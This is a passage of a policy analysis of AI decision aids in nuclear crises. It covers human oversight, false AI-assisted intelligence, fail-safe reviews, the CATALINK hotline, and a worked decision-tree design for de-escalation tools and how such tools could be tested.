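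The running example shows how far software can move an outcome while a person keeps the decision. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 10 per cent. With all three options available, the cheap step is best, at an expected cost of 4. Now suppose the software puts the chance at 30 per cent and offers only inaction and the costly step. Their expected costs appear to be

inaction: 0.3 × 50 = 15,

costly step: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13,

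so a careful commander chooses the costly step. At the true probability its expected cost is 11, nearly three times that of the cheap step. The commander had full authority and compared the options correctly, but one of the inputs was wrong and the best option was missing.

An incident during the Iran war shows the same problem outside nuclear command. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because they believed it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war".

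The public does not know how the analyst used AI or what contrary evidence was available, so Keating's suggestion that this is a textbook case of automation bias is premature. The case is better evidence of the gap in the rules. If the account is right, people were in charge throughout, and the nuclear commitments did not apply because nobody was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon. Yet boarding the ship could have led to inadvertent escalation between two nuclear powers.

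### Making human control testable

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes minimum conditions for human control. Leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. An inspector could check whether screens label AI-produced assessments and measure, in an exercise, how many minutes leaders have left to decide after an assessment arrives.

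Checking whether people can challenge the machine is harder. A command could insert false assessments into drills and count how many the officers catch. To be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 90 per cent, it would need 29 drills without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For a standard of 99 per cent, it would need about 300. Changes to the software could make earlier results unreliable. According to Keating, Palantir has changed Maven since the Minab strike so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations.

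Kimball proposes "firebreaks", built-in barriers that a system cannot pass without human approval. One would physically separate the AI used in early warning from the authority to launch. Insiders could easily check this separation, but it would not stop a false assessment from reaching a leader. NORAD's computer could not launch anything in November 1979 either, yet the false attack it reported still appeared in several command centres. Kimball would also prohibit AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or for further strikes once a nuclear war has begun. This would do more to limit software's influence on a leader's decision, because it restricts the options software can offer.

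Williams describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. AI weakens both assumptions, so Williams wants reviewers to examine intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support as well as launch controls. The reviews would then cover systems such as Maven if those systems' output could reach a nuclear decision.

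A review can reassure a government about its own forces, but it gives a rival who cannot see the results little reason to feel safer. Kimball therefore suggests that nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI and their safeguards to an international group of experts. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) made a more modest request, asking the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT to issue a joint statement in support of fail-safe measures. That spring's NPT conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

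In July, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Their *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) also asks states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and strengthen crisis communications. These older ideas may do as much for human control as any rule about software, because an officer who has an hour instead of six minutes can do more to check a doubtful assessment.

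### The case for better tools

Strict limits could also keep out software that prevents mistakes. Agahi argues that AI could screen out false missile tracks and detect faulty sensors. In the earlier missile-warning example, false alarms led to a threat assessment conference every 137 days on average, and a conference raised the probability of an attack to only 0.14 per cent. Suppose new software screens out 90 per cent of those false alarms but also dismisses 1 per cent of real attacks. False conferences would then occur about once in 1,370 days, and a conference would multiply the odds of an attack by

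0.99 × 1,370 ≈ 1,356,

which gives a probability of about 1.3 per cent. Officers would face far fewer false alarms and would have better reason to take the remaining ones seriously.

The 1 per cent figure is the weak point, because engineers can test the software on missile trials and simulations but not on real nuclear attacks. The software might also have missed the error of November 1979, because the test data that caused it imitated a real attack. A program that looked for faulty equipment might have done better in June 1980, when the number of missiles reported changed without any sensible pattern.

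Some Chinese experts make a similar case. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions. In 2022, an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgement. These are arguments rather than test results, and other Chinese experts fear that AI will intensify escalation. Still, the arguments suggest that Washington and Beijing might find it easier to discuss preventing false alarms than to discuss giving up AI.

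Better detection does not reveal why the other side is moving its forces. Agahi acknowledges that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that AI may lack. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, is more hopeful, arguing that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways" while they still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The experiments with language models give some reason to doubt this, because the models' advice varied with the wording of the question and the country they were advising.

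Any benefit also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Stanley promotes AI as a way to make better decisions faster, while critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can check it (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If software produces an assessment in one minute instead of four, a command can spend the other three minutes checking it, which none of the seven commitments requires, or act three minutes sooner.

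## Designs for a tool that warns of unintended escalation and proposes ways out

Several researchers have proposed software that would give leaders more time or better options in a crisis. Most proposals are short sketches, and none describes a tool that a command has tested. A separate project, CATALINK, would let leaders securely ask each other what is going on.

### Software that saves time or questions a plan

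Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early-warning systems could find patterns faster than people can, giving leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Agahi describes one method, which uses software to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Both warn that such systems can be wrong. The proposal would help mainly with accidents, since it would not show what a rival intends.

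*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) considers an AI adviser for people who have to interpret a rival's moves. Chivvis and Kavanagh gave a group of experts an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that an assistant might slow a decision down, but that the delay might be worth it if the assistant challenged the group's assumptions, criticised its preferred plan or added options it had overlooked. They also thought groupthink would get worse if people deferred to the assistant. One expert compared using it to having Henry Kissinger in the room. Because the assistant was hypothetical,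 the workshop shows what experts would ask about one but not whether they would resist deferring to it.

The RUSI article on simulated nuclear wars proposes several specialised models instead of one adviser. One might estimate how the adversary sees events, another the military effects of a move, and another how the fighting could end. Together they would aim to map the paths a crisis could take rather than predict which one it will take. This is a sensible way to find options, but a commander choosing between two of them needs some idea of which path is more likely.

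Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants models to estimate the probabilities of an adversary's possible responses. In his example, American planners consider a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan. A model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among others.

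The figures are illustrative, but they show where such a tool would be weakest. If a staff rates a nuclear strike on Guam as a loss of 100 and one on Hawaii as a loss of 1,000, the 10 per cent chance of the Guam strike adds 10 to the expected loss and the 2 per cent chance of the Hawaii strike adds 20. The smallest probability then matters most, and no record of past cases could show whether it should be 2 per cent or half a per cent. Peters also proposes having a model rank nuclear options by their chance of ending the war, but every option in that ranking is a strike. He argues that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they can predict an adversary better than people can, but nobody has yet shown that they can do so in a nuclear crisis.

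*Preventing a flash war*, a paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes an automatic pause for military AI, modelled on the "circuit breakers" that stop share trading when prices move too fast. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and helped cause losses of about $1 trillion within minutes. Kyle Brown, an American army officer, and two co-authors want arms treaties to require such a pause. Software would combine growth in the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon into an escalation score. If the score rose too fast, autonomous weapons and decision aids would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued.

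Brown and his co-authors acknowledge that no central authority controls a battlefield, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. They also address the objection that an aggressor could take what it wants while staying below the trigger, replying that the score could count subtler aggression and the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. They accept that defenders might still lose some early fights, but a government about to lose territory probably would not accept that risk.

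In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) come closest to a plan for building such a tool. American and British agencies would first agree on common standards for conflict data. They would then develop a set of separate models, whose outputs analysts would compare and treat as data points rather than finished intelligence. Finally, they would build a simulation and run it thousands of times to see how conflicts might break out. One of the two uses the paper finds most promising is outlining possible outcomes immediately after a shock, which is also when a commander most needs ways to de-escalate. But the plan is mainly about what China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might do, and it does not cover how American or British actions look to those governments.

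### CATALINK

A commander who wants to ask a rival a question needs a channel that both sides trust. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, some of which have no direct line between their leaders or armed forces. No hotline connects several nuclear states at once. To fill these gaps, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, developed the idea of CATALINK at meetings in 2019. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) described it as a new kind of hotline.

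*The CATALINK Brief* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes the system's three parts. A leader would type a text message on a simple device called the Puck, and a second unit, the Broker, would choose a route for it. One possible route is the ROCCS, an always-on network that would relay messages over several frequencies in case war had damaged the usual lines. A message would arrive within minutes, which is fast enough to explain an exercise or a stray aircraft but would use up a good part of a missile's flight time.

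The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* describes a system that would be separate from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Each state would build its own devices from a published design, with parts from suppliers it trusts. Two leaders could message each other only after encryption keys had been exchanged in person, so governments would have to prepare before a crisis. The keys would protect against forged messages, which matter more now that software can imitate a leader's voice, but they could not show that a genuine message was honest.

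Switzerland and Germany have promised to support the CATALINK hotline project through 2027. In May 2026 the project was still developing its design and looking for state supporters. Most nuclear-armed states would have to join for it to become a global hotline, though the Institute for Security and Technology thinks it could be useful with fewer. The institute lists mutual distrust among the reasons states neglect hotlines, and a better device would not remove that distrust. CATALINK also gives no warning and suggests no message, so people could use it to carry out one branch of a decision tree, but it would not help them choose that branch.

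In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) found evidence in documents that events shape leaders' views more than any diplomatic message does, but that private messages communicate more precisely than public statements. This suggests combining private messages with visible actions. For example, a private question is probably more convincing if the rival can see at the same time that an exercise has stopped.

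### How the parts could fit together

None of these proposals covers every step from warning of unintended escalation to choosing a response. The design below combines them with lessons from earlier cases, and nobody has built it. It suits crises that develop over hours or weeks, not missiles already in flight.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reports on both sides' movements, exercises and statements enter with their source and date | Watch centre |
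| Estimate | Analysts and software give separate probabilities for misreading, deliberate attack and other explanations | Intelligence staff |
| Options | Officers choose from a list vetted in peacetime and add new ideas | Operations staff, with diplomats |
| Losses | A table gives the loss from each option under each explanation | Political leader, in peacetime |
| Expected costs | Software folds back the tree and finds the thresholds | Operations staff |
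| Display | One screen shows the estimate, the options and the evidence against the leading explanation | Watch centre, for every level |
| Decision | A person chooses an option, including one not on the list | Commander within his or her authority, otherwise the political leader |
| Record | Software stores what each person saw and chose, and when | Watch centre |
| Review | Inspectors compare forecasts with events and look for options that nobody considered | A body outside the chain of command |

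The inputs have to include the command's own exercise calendar, which an intelligence staff may not have. Without it, the tool cannot show that the rival started mobilising the day after an exercise began. Each report also needs a label identifying any other reports that came from the same source or passed through the same computer.

To make the estimate, the staff judges how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true. Analysts write down their own figures before they see the software's. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, so the screen would show the spread of answers as well as the average.

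The list of options should always include a way to contact the rival, a pause and a defensive step that the rival is unlikely to notice. Diplomats, lawyers and operations officers would check each option in peacetime, for example by testing whether anyone answers the hotline. The list also needs an empty row where officers can write in an option of their own. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that menus generated by algorithms may leave out creative human solutions, and officers are more likely to think of one if the form has room for it.

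Each option would come with answers to four questions from *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Can others see the response? Can the command reverse it? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow later choices before anyone is confident about what is happening? A call to the rival's headquarters does well on all four, while a public promise to defend an ally does badly on most.

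The losses act as the tree's weights, and the political leader should approve them because they express what the country would sacrifice to avoid a war. The operations staff could recalculate the tree with other losses, and a commander could show that version beside the approved one, but neither could replace the approved version. Watch officers and the software's developers could not change the losses. During a crisis, only the leader or a deputy named in advance could change them, and the record would keep the old figures, the new ones and the reason for the change.

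Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that the agency that builds an AI adviser may gain influence, because the agency's assumptions shape the advice. They add that defence departments have the most money to build one. The foreign ministry should therefore help vet the options and put its own suggested losses on the screen.

### A pause or a higher alert

Suppose a rival moves armoured units towards the border while the command is holding an exercise. The rival may be mistaking the exercise for invasion preparations, or it may be about to attack. The staff could pause the exercise and ask the rival what it is doing, or raise the alert level. The losses used in this example are invented.

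| Option | Loss if the rival is misreading | Loss if it is attacking | Expected at 50% misreading | Expected at 60% misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and query | 2 | 30 | 16 | 13.2 |
| Raise the alert | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 14 |

If q is the chance of misreading, the expected costs are

pause and query: 2q + 30(1 − q) = 30 − 28q,

raise the alert: 20q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 15q.

Pausing is better when 30 − 28q < 5 + 15q, that is, when q is above 25/43, or about 58 per cent.

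If the true chance is 50 per cent but the tool shows 60, the commander sees an expected loss of 13.2 for pausing and 14 for raising the alert, and pauses. The true expected loss is 16 for pausing and 12.5 for raising the alert, so an error of ten percentage points has raised the expected loss by more than a quarter. Developers who hope to calm crises may be slow to notice such an error, because it favours the restraint they want. The same error would do no harm if the true chance were 30 or 80 per cent, because the commander would make the same choice.

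The threshold also depends on the losses. If the defence ministry rates the loss from pausing when facing an attack at 60 instead of 30, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. If the foreign ministry rates it at 20, the threshold falls to 45 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of misreading, the two ministries would recommend opposite steps even if they agreed completely about the intelligence.

The best remedy may be a third option. Suppose the staff could query the rival and quietly prepare its own defences, at a loss of 6 if the rival is misreading and 12 if it is attacking. If q is the probability that the rival is misreading, the expected loss is 12 − 6q, which is lower than for either of the other options when q is between 33 and 82 per cent. At 50 per cent it is 9. The tool's ten-point error then makes no difference, because the commander would choose the same step at 50 and at 60 per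 cent.

However, a rival can discover quiet preparations, as happened with the Soviet ones during Able Archer, and may feel deceived if the discovery follows a friendly question. If discovery raises the loss in the case of misreading to 20, the same as for an open alert, and the chance of misreading is 50%, the third option is still best as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%.

### Too few cases to learn from

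Nuclear crises are rare, so developers have little data to train or test such a tool. Messmer adds that a system trained on other crises may miss or misinterpret the signals in a nuclear one. The existing cases can also mislead, because a short record without a nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was low. The same is true of the false missile alarms, none of which led to nuclear war.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the risk of war between the great powers was high during the Cold War, and that they avoided it by managing that risk, sometimes barely. They had direct communication, hours in which to decide and a shared sense of which lines not to cross. Software trained on that record could produce a low probability of war without showing which of these had kept it low. Existing data would not help much to identify them. Balakrishnan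 and colleagues report that very little information is collected systematically on what stabilises a situation after a crisis.

In an account of expert workshops on AI and nuclear war, RAND replies that simulations, wargames and exercises could supply some of the missing experience, and that people lack real experience too. But simulations can show only whether the software handles a tree correctly, not whether the probabilities are right, because the designer decides how frightened a simulated government is.

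A more modest tool could forecast events that happen often enough to test its accuracy, such as whether a rival will answer a call within an hour or whether its troops will go home when an exercise ends. An analyst would still have to judge what the forecasts imply about the rival's intentions, but at least some of the probabilities in the decision tree would come from forecasts whose accuracy had been checked.

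### When the response changes the odds

The tree above treats the chance of misreading as a fact about the rival that the command can estimate before it acts, but what the rival does next also depends on what the command chooses. RSIS describes how a reasonable precaution can become part of the crisis, since extra surveillance may look like a search for targets and talks with allies like the start of a coalition. Leaders may then be responding to reactions they caused.

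Professionals notice this danger and sometimes accept it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes 2023 games in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised an invented nuclear power. They could choose from 24 responses, divided equally among diplomatic, informational, military and economic steps. The players wanted more surveillance of the rival. Some feared that the rival's software would mistake the surveillance for escalation or that the rival's leaders would feel pressed to deploy forces, but the players decided that the information was worth the risk.

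The loss of 20 for raising the alert against a frightened rival depends on a guess about how likely the alert is to provoke an attack. Suppose the alert itself costs 5, and the other 15 comes from a 30 per cent chance of provoking an attack with a loss of 50. If the chance of provocation is instead 10 per cent, the loss is 10, and pausing is better only when the chance of misreading exceeds 76 per cent. If the chance of provocation is 50 per cent, the loss is 30 and the threshold falls to 47 per cent. Nobody can measure the chance of provocation well enough to say where the threshold should be between 47 and 76 per cent.

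The objection is therefore correct about any tool that gives one fixed set of probabilities for all options. Peters's approach is better in this respect because it gives separate reactions for each action. The staff would also write down the expected reaction before each step and compare it with what the rival does. If they expected pausing an exercise to bring a partial pull-back within two days, but the rival sends more tanks instead, that is evidence against misreading. Either way, the estimate made before the pause is out of date, because the pause has changed the situation.

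### A rival who knows how the tool works

RAND lists several ways a rival might deceive a tool that favours restraint. The rival could hack the system, behave for years in ways that set a false precedent in the training data, or arrange its troop movements and statements in a pattern that produces the wrong answer. The last method does not require access to the software.

Suppose that, after a query, a frightened rival pulls back some of its forward units 60 per cent of the time and a real attacker 10 per cent. If the two are equally likely beforehand, a pull-back raises the chance of misreading to 86 per cent (odds of 6 to 1). If attackers learn that the tool treats a pull-back as reassuring, they may pull back 50 per cent of the time. A pull-back then raises the chance to only 55 per cent (odds of 1.2 to 1), which is below the threshold for pausing. A tool that still used the old rates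 would show 86 per cent and recommend the pause. The best signs are those an attacker could not fake without setting back its own attack, such as sending bridging equipment and fuel a long way back from the border.

A rival could also stay just inside the limits. If it knows that the command will pause whenever an incident looks like a mistake, it can make many small gains that look like mistakes. Pausing may be right each time, but ten losses of 3 add up to 30. The tool should therefore keep a running record of who gains from the incidents. If they are accidents that favour either side equally often, the chance that five in a row will favour the rival is only 1 in 32.

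RAND considers having a state share its algorithm with its adversary. This would make it easier for the adversary to go right up to the threshold or to subvert the software. But a command should assume that an enemy will obtain the algorithm anyway. Before anyone uses the tool, it should therefore be robust enough to keep working if the algorithm is disclosed. Sharing the algorithm might then reduce fear and make miscalculation much less likely.

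The CSIS games give some support for openness. One randomly chosen group learned how much AI the rival used, and the other did not. The severity of their first responses did not differ significantly, but after widespread conventional attacks in the last round, the uninformed group chose significantly stronger conventional responses. With 29 players, this result is only suggestive. A reasonable compromise would be to tell rivals that the tool exists, what it is for and which actions would count as reassuring, but not the losses or thresholds it uses.

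Each side may be tempted to interfere with the other's software. Players in the CSIS game who knew about the rival's AI discussed ways to confuse the software that helped its leaders understand the crisis. If that software was helping to keep frightened leaders calm, such an attack could provoke a war, even if it was meant to prevent one.

### Speed, and warnings the other side cannot see

Earlier warning can leave less time to think. SIPRI (2025) warns that decision support systems may push officials to react faster and so increase the risk of miscalculation. The RSIS commentary explains how this can happen even with a perfectly accurate sensor. Leaders often feel able to respond before they are confident about what an event means, because a limited precaution seems safer than waiting. If the command acts as soon as it decides, an earlier warning gives it no more time to think and only gives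 the rival longer to watch the force move.

The remedy is a rule that would let officers take internal steps immediately, such as calling in more analysts, but delay visible steps until a set hour unless the evidence of an attack passed a high threshold. The delay would sometimes do harm, and RSIS accepts that waiting may be the greater risk in some crises. The threshold must still be low enough to let a commander respond to a real attack, so the rule will sometimes allow a response to a false alarm.

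Rivals may also distrust warnings from each other's private systems. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing AI laboratories, each with its own early-warning system. Each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Even compelling warnings can fail to bring about joint action, because each laboratory may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. The comparison with armies is only an analogy, but a general would have similar reasons to doubt the other side's computer if it indicated that he was misreading events. Each command may also become more certain of its own reading because its private system seems to confirm it.

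*Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) presents an economic model of people who may attack, as in a run on a bank, either because something is wrong or because they panic. If a prompt alert always warns of an impending disaster, everyone does best to wait for it, and the panic disappears. Two armies that trusted a common alert would have less reason to strike early out of fear. But while depositors can rely on a regulator, an army planning a surprise attack would try to keep the alert from sounding. This approach seems more useful for accidents, which neither side wants to hide from the other for long.

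The command can also send evidence that the rival can check, such as the day an exercise will end and the road the troops will leave by, instead of conclusions. Telling the rival that it has a 60 per cent chance of being mistaken gives it nothing to check and may cause offence.

### What a fair trial would measure

A trial of this tool could follow the CSIS games, in which both groups faced the same crisis and the rival's moves were fixed in advance. It would randomly assign teams of officers and diplomats to four conditions: no aid, a printed list of options, the working tool, and a tool with deliberate errors. The printed list is included because it may provide most of the benefit at almost no cost. The rival would be misreading events in some crises and preparing to attack in others, and the teams would not know which. Some sessions would also need people to play the rival, since a fixed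 script cannot show how an opponent reacts to a pause.

Researchers would need many more than 29 participants. If the tool raised the share of good choices from 50 to 60 per cent, they would need nearly 400 independent decisions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance. With 15 in each group, they could expect to detect only a difference of about 45 percentage points or more.

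Games cannot test calibration for real crises, because the experimenters decide how often the rival attacks. To measure calibration, a command would have to run the tool on live events for a year or more without letting its forecasts influence anyone. Reviewers would compare the stated probabilities with what happened, and count false alarms and misses at each level of command. They should look most closely at errors near a threshold, because those are the errors that change decisions.

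In the games, researchers would record how many options a team discussed before choosing, and whether any came from outside the tool's list. At least one crisis should have a good solution that the list omits. Researchers would also time how long after the warning the team took its first step that the rival could see, because a team that reaches its final decision slowly may already have sent aircraft in the first ten minutes.

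Deliberate errors in the tool's readings would show how much the safeguards help. Kahn and colleagues gave cadets wrong advice about pictures of aircraft, and the same method would work here. The false readings should sometimes favour restraint and sometimes a higher alert, since a team might resist one kind of error and follow the other. The results would also indicate how reliable the tool has to be. Suppose it reduces the average loss by 4 when it is right and adds 10 when it is wrong. It is then worth using only if it is wrong less than 4/14 (about 29 per cent) of the time. If better training for the teams halves the harm from its errors, the acceptable error rate rises to about 44 per cent.
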